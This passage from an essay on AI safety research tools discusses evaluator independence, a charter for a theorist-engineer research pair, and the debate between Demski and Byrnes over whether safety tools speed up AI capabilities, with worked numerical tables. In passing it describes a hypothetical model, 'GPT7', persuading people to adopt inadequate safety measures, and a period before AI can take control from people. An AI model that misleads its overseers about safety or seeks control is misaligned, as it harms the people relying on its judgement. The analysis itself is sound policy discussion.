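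Goodfire's role is the closest to a paired engineer's. Its staff will use their own software to examine the internals of OpenAI's models during training, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can fix the problems Goodfire finds. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but people who help to repair a model are poorly placed to certify it. A paired researcher can't verify a tool they helped to design for the same reason.

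Outside investigators also need enough time to use their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Investigators who rely on a model like the one they are examining may reintroduce the shared blind spot that outside review was supposed to avoid.

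### A charter for one pair

Suppose a grant-maker pays a theorist and a senior engineer to work together for a year. The theorist studies when one agent can safely trust another. Before the engineer starts, all three agree to the following terms, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

1. The theorist writes one page setting out the research question, why an answer would make AI safer, and what would count as progress. Only the theorist can change it, and every change carries a date and a reason.
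2. The theorist spends four days a week on that question and one day with the engineer. On each new problem, the theorist works for a day without the tool and saves the notes before opening it.
3. The theorist's grant runs for the full year whatever happens to the tool. If the project stops early, the engineer receives three months' pay.
4. During the first six months, the theorist sets aside 24 pieces of work of similar size, such as lemmas or searches for known results. A random draw assigns 12 to be done with the tool and 12 without it. The theorist writes up all 24 in their own words.
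5. The grant-maker appoints a judge who knows the field, has never used the tool and prefers a different approach to safety. The judge marks serious errors in the 24 pieces before learning which ones involved the tool, and can talk privately to either member of the pair.
6. After six months the project stops unless two conditions hold. The pieces done with the tool must contain no more serious errors than the others, and the judge must be able to name progress on the theorist's page that the tool helped to bring about. It also stops if the theorist loses more than a quarter of the protected days over any two months. The judge decides, and neither member of the pair can overrule the decision.

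If the judge spends two hours on each piece, the marking takes 48 hours, or about six working days, which costs little compared with two salaries. Finding a judge is harder, because the theorist's field may contain only a few dozen people, many of whom will know the theorist well.

The stopping rule needs both conditions because 24 pieces are too few to rely on the error count alone. If half the theorist's unaided pieces contain a serious error and a good tool cuts that to a quarter, the good tool would fail the error test about one time in 15. A tool that made no difference would pass 58 per cent of the time, so passing is very weak evidence that a tool helps. Also requiring progress makes a useless tool less likely to be kept, although the judge has to assess progress without a count.

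The comparison also can't detect any blind spot that the theorist develops over several months of using the tool, because the theorist would carry it into the 12 pieces done without the tool and both sets of work would suffer equally. The judge has to look for this in the dated changes to the theorist's page and in the notes from the unaided days. If the questions have moved steadily towards ones that the tool answers easily, the judge should ask the theorist, without the engineer present, whether the earlier questions had stopped mattering.

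## Do tools for safety researchers also speed up AI capabilities?

Capability spillover is the extent to which a tool made for safety research also speeds up the building of more powerful AI. A charter that keeps a theorist's research independent of the tool can't stop other people from finding the tool useful. In 2024, a commenter on Demski's *LLMs for Alignment Research* argued that an AI that collaborates well on complex topics would also help people who plan data centres, study reinforcement learning (training by reward), or try to get copies of an AI to work together. The commenter thought Demski was really proposing to build generally useful AI and have "the good guys" use it first.

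Demski rejected this description. His defence is strongest for training an existing model on safety researchers' feedback. The model would get more and better feedback on safety research than on other subjects, so it should improve most at that. Better tools for giving feedback are harder to defend, because Demski agreed that people could use them to improve a model at anything. He thought they would only slightly worsen the problem companies already have of deciding when a chatbot should help and when it should refuse. He accepted that the commenter's description fitted links to proof assistants.

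Even the targeted training may speed up capabilities work, depending on what the model learns from it. A chip designer gains nothing if a theorist's corrections teach the model which papers on trust between agents are relevant. But the most valuable corrections may well be more general. If they teach the model to notice when a proof assumes its conclusion, it becomes more useful to anyone who needs a proof, including someone analysing a training algorithm.

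A pair could check for this by testing the model on 100 safety problems and 100 capabilities problems before and after the training. If it solves 40 of each beforehand, then 55 safety problems and 42 capabilities problems afterwards, the gain is mostly specific to safety. Chen and colleagues tested their retrained models on mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions to check that the models hadn't got worse. A spillover test would instead measure improvement, on tasks closer to AI development, such as making a training run cheaper.

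### A shared interest in sound reasoning

By February 2025 Demski had gone further, suggesting in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* that it might be time for people concerned with safety to work on some capabilities directly. If the most likely disaster starts with a convincing but false safety plan, as in Wentworth's story about slop, then safety and capabilities researchers both want models that reason soundly.

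Demski calls the missing quality coherence. A coherent model would apply its understanding of human morality when writing code as well as when discussing ethics, and would use what it has learned wherever it is relevant. It would follow valid reasoning even when that led away from the answer it was heading for, and would recognise gaps in its knowledge. Demski suggests looking for ways to achieve this in logical induction, a mathematical theory of uncertain reasoning in which imaginary traders bet on whether statements are true. Some people he knows had long thought it dangerous for AI companies to borrow from this theory, because it might make their models more capable. He now thinks it could be worth the risk.

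Demski illustrates this with an invented technique that gets a model to use its knowledge consistently. In one scenario, the inventor keeps it secret. Two years later, "GPT7" persuades everyone to adopt inadequate safety measures, and humanity dies out soon afterwards. In the other, the inventor publishes the technique and companies adopt it. GPT7 then assesses its own safety proposals realistically, and AI progress is faster but much safer. Demski admits that the technique is unrealistically good, so the story clarifies his view but is weak evidence for it.

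He expects anti-slop research to speed up capabilities. He compares the AI companies to a reckless teenager who is likely to run off a cliff eventually, and the research to magic shoes that increase both speed and wisdom. He would give the teenager the shoes if there is any chance of the teenager reaching adulthood.

### One day for one day

His main critic in the comments was the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, whose replies are collected in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*. Byrnes argues that if a project brings both helpful and dangerous abilities forward by a day, safety researchers gain nothing, since they could get equally good models by waiting six months. He concludes that they should work only on tools that do not help overcome the main bottlenecks to dangerous AI. His example is JargonBot, which explains technical terms on the forum LessWrong and is very unlikely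 to bring superintelligence closer.

Mateusz Bagiński, defending Demski's argument as he understood it, had in mind three days of helpful progress for every day of dangerous progress. Byrnes put the ratio at one to one. He thinks the main ability AI still needs to become dangerous is forming a correct, coherent understanding of any complex subject, and that anti-slop research aims to provide this ability. Bagiński replied that an AI might master one subject without mastering them all, or suggest clever mathematical ideas for a person to sift. Such an AI would be close to the assistant Demski had wanted in 2024.

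Byrnes's argument also depends on there being no other bottleneck between sound reasoning and superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence requires sound reasoning and more computing power than anyone will have before 2035. Safety researchers would then have two years to use sound reasoning if it arrives in 2033, and six if anti-slop research brings it forward to 2029. But if superintelligence always follows sound reasoning by a year, they get one year either way. Byrnes thinks the world already has far more computing power than superintelligence needs. This is disputed, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists shortages of computing power among the things that could slow automated AI research.

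Demski's argument depends on different premises. Slop must be a bigger danger than scheming, and the companies must already be racing, so that a little more speed does little extra harm. The companies must also listen when a model admits that it can't solve the problem. Demski says that if they wouldn't, sharing almost any capabilities insight with them would be a bad idea. Byrnes expects somebody to build superintelligence whether the AI answers with slop or "I don't know".

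There is some evidence that companies will accept a delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace. But this is Anthropic's own account, and delaying a product is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

### The ratio and the time left

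Suppose capabilities research will reach a dangerous level in 60 months at its present speed. The table shows how much safety research people would complete by then, in months of work at today's pace.

| Effect of the tool | Months left | Safety work completed | Safety speed ÷ capabilities speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Both fields 20% faster | 50 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Safety 20% faster, capabilities 2% faster | 58.8 | 70.6 | 1.18 |
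| Safety 2% faster, capabilities 20% faster | 50 | 51 | 0.85 |

A tool that speeds up both fields by 20 per cent leaves the amount of safety work unchanged but shortens the time available by ten months. Governments lose those months too, and the tool doesn't help them pass laws faster. A tool that speeds up safety by 20 per cent and capabilities by 2 per cent raises the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress by about 18 per cent and shortens the time available by only about five weeks.

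*Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI is available for safety research for only half as long before a stronger one replaces it. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but can't yet take control from people. Spillover from safety tools into capabilities would shorten this period. Carlsmith thinks it may be the best time to slow down, but he isn't sure it exists or will last long enough to be useful.

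Having less time can also have an advantage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a trade-off in which slower development gives researchers more safety knowledge at each level of capability, but people also spend more months living with AI at that level. If each of those months carries some risk, a tool that speeds up safety and capabilities research equally could slightly reduce the total risk, because researchers would know just as much at each level and people would spend less time there. Nobody knows how large these effects are because, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out, no one has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

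Demski thinks a single scale for safety and capabilities is too simple, partly because it ignores mistakes. Suppose only half of the 60 months of safety work produces sound results. An anti-slop tool that speeds up both fields by 20 per cent and raises that share to 70 per cent would give 42 months of sound work instead of 30. Capabilities researchers might benefit less from avoiding mistakes, because they can quickly test whether a change improves a model and discard it if it doesn't. Demski worries more about changes that seem to work at first and cause trouble later. But if Byrnes is right about the bottleneck, the tool could speed up capabilities by much more than 20 per cent, and a speed-up of 68 per cent would cancel the whole gain in sound safety work.

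### Ways to limit spillover

A pair can limit who benefits from its tool in several ways, but each also keeps the tool from some safety researchers.

| Measure | Cost in reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on one research programme's problems | Suits one researcher and a few others with similar work | General reasoning skills still carry over |
| Give access only to vetted safety researchers | Leaves out newcomers and anyone the pair doesn't know | Users can describe or copy the method |
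| Tie the tool to a safety codebase | Helps only people who use that codebase | A coding agent can adapt it |
| Delay publication | Makes other safety researchers wait too | Ideas leak, and the tool may be out of date by then |

Restricting access to a tool isn't always better than releasing it openly. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers, and the tool makes each user 20 per cent faster. If 500 of them use it after an open release, safety research as a whole speeds up by 10 per cent. If only 50 vetted researchers get access, it speeds up by 1 per cent. If the open release also speeds up capabilities by 2 per cent and the restricted one doesn't speed them up at all, the open release raises the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress by about 8 per cent, and the restricted one raises it by only 1 per cent. Restriction does better only if the open release would speed up capabilities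 by more than about 9 per cent. A search tool for papers on agent foundations is very unlikely to do that, but a general method for sounder reasoning might.

The need for funding can also lead developers to release a tool more widely. One commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* was founding a safety start-up based on reducing slop and had been pitching it to venture capitalists. Investors will usually want far more customers than the few hundred vetted researchers Coordinal planned to serve.

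Tying a tool to a safety problem gives limited protection against its use in capabilities work. A capabilities team could probably adapt the code that Anthropic published for its weak-to-strong agents to raise a different score. The practical harm may still be small, because such code adds little for companies with large engineering teams that can build similar software themselves.

The commenters disagreed most about when to share such ideas with AI companies. One wanted to keep ideas like Demski's within a small trusted group until perhaps two to eight months before AI began improving itself rapidly, then take them to the leading companies. This commenter expected the ideas to leak from the companies within about a year. Demski thought the plan was doomed because training runs would keep getting more expensive and outsiders would find it ever harder to contribute. He favoured approaching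 the companies early. The commenter replied that a company would listen to anyone who demonstrated a more than tenfold efficiency gain on a small model. That might well be true, but a gain that large would also enormously boost capabilities.

### Attempts to measure it

Companies don't yet keep the records that would show whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety, based on one week of best-effort labels. Even perfect labels wouldn't show whether safety is keeping up, because an experiment correctly labelled as safety research can also advance capabilities, a case the paper models separately.

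Chan and colleagues ask companies to track the automation of safety and capabilities research separately. They think the easiest methods are testing AI on both kinds of research task and surveying staff in both kinds of team. More tests of safety work would help, since existing tests mostly cover software engineering. They suspect safety research will be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure, but the paper only proposes measures and doesn't report results from using them.

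METR's studies show that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, but a survey could still compare teams. If safety staff report working 1.5 times as fast with AI and capabilities staff report working twice as fast, the ratio between the two speedups is right only if both groups exaggerate by the same proportion.

Chan and colleagues also suggest randomised trials, which would avoid this problem but require a lot of work. If tasks vary as much as they did in METR's first trial, a company would need several hundred tasks in each field, more than any pair could complete, to have an even chance of distinguishing a 20 per cent speedup from a 2 per cent one.

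Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) describes agent software that a safety team built for its own researchers, few of whom adopted it. The agents were very good at running well-specified experiments but poor at interpreting the results and choosing what to do next. By the time the researchers had reduced a project to a score the agents could improve, they had already done most of the work. The same software would help capabilities projects more if they start with a clear score more often than safety projects do, but the team didn't test this.

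Arcadia Impact wants the leading companies to report, separately for safety and capabilities, which parts of research they have automated, how much faster their researchers really work, what still slows them down and how they monitor the agents. If companies can't publish all of this, Arcadia Impact suggests that outsiders make estimates from the experience of independent safety organisations. Those organisations can report how much AI helps their work, but most have no capabilities team to compare it with.
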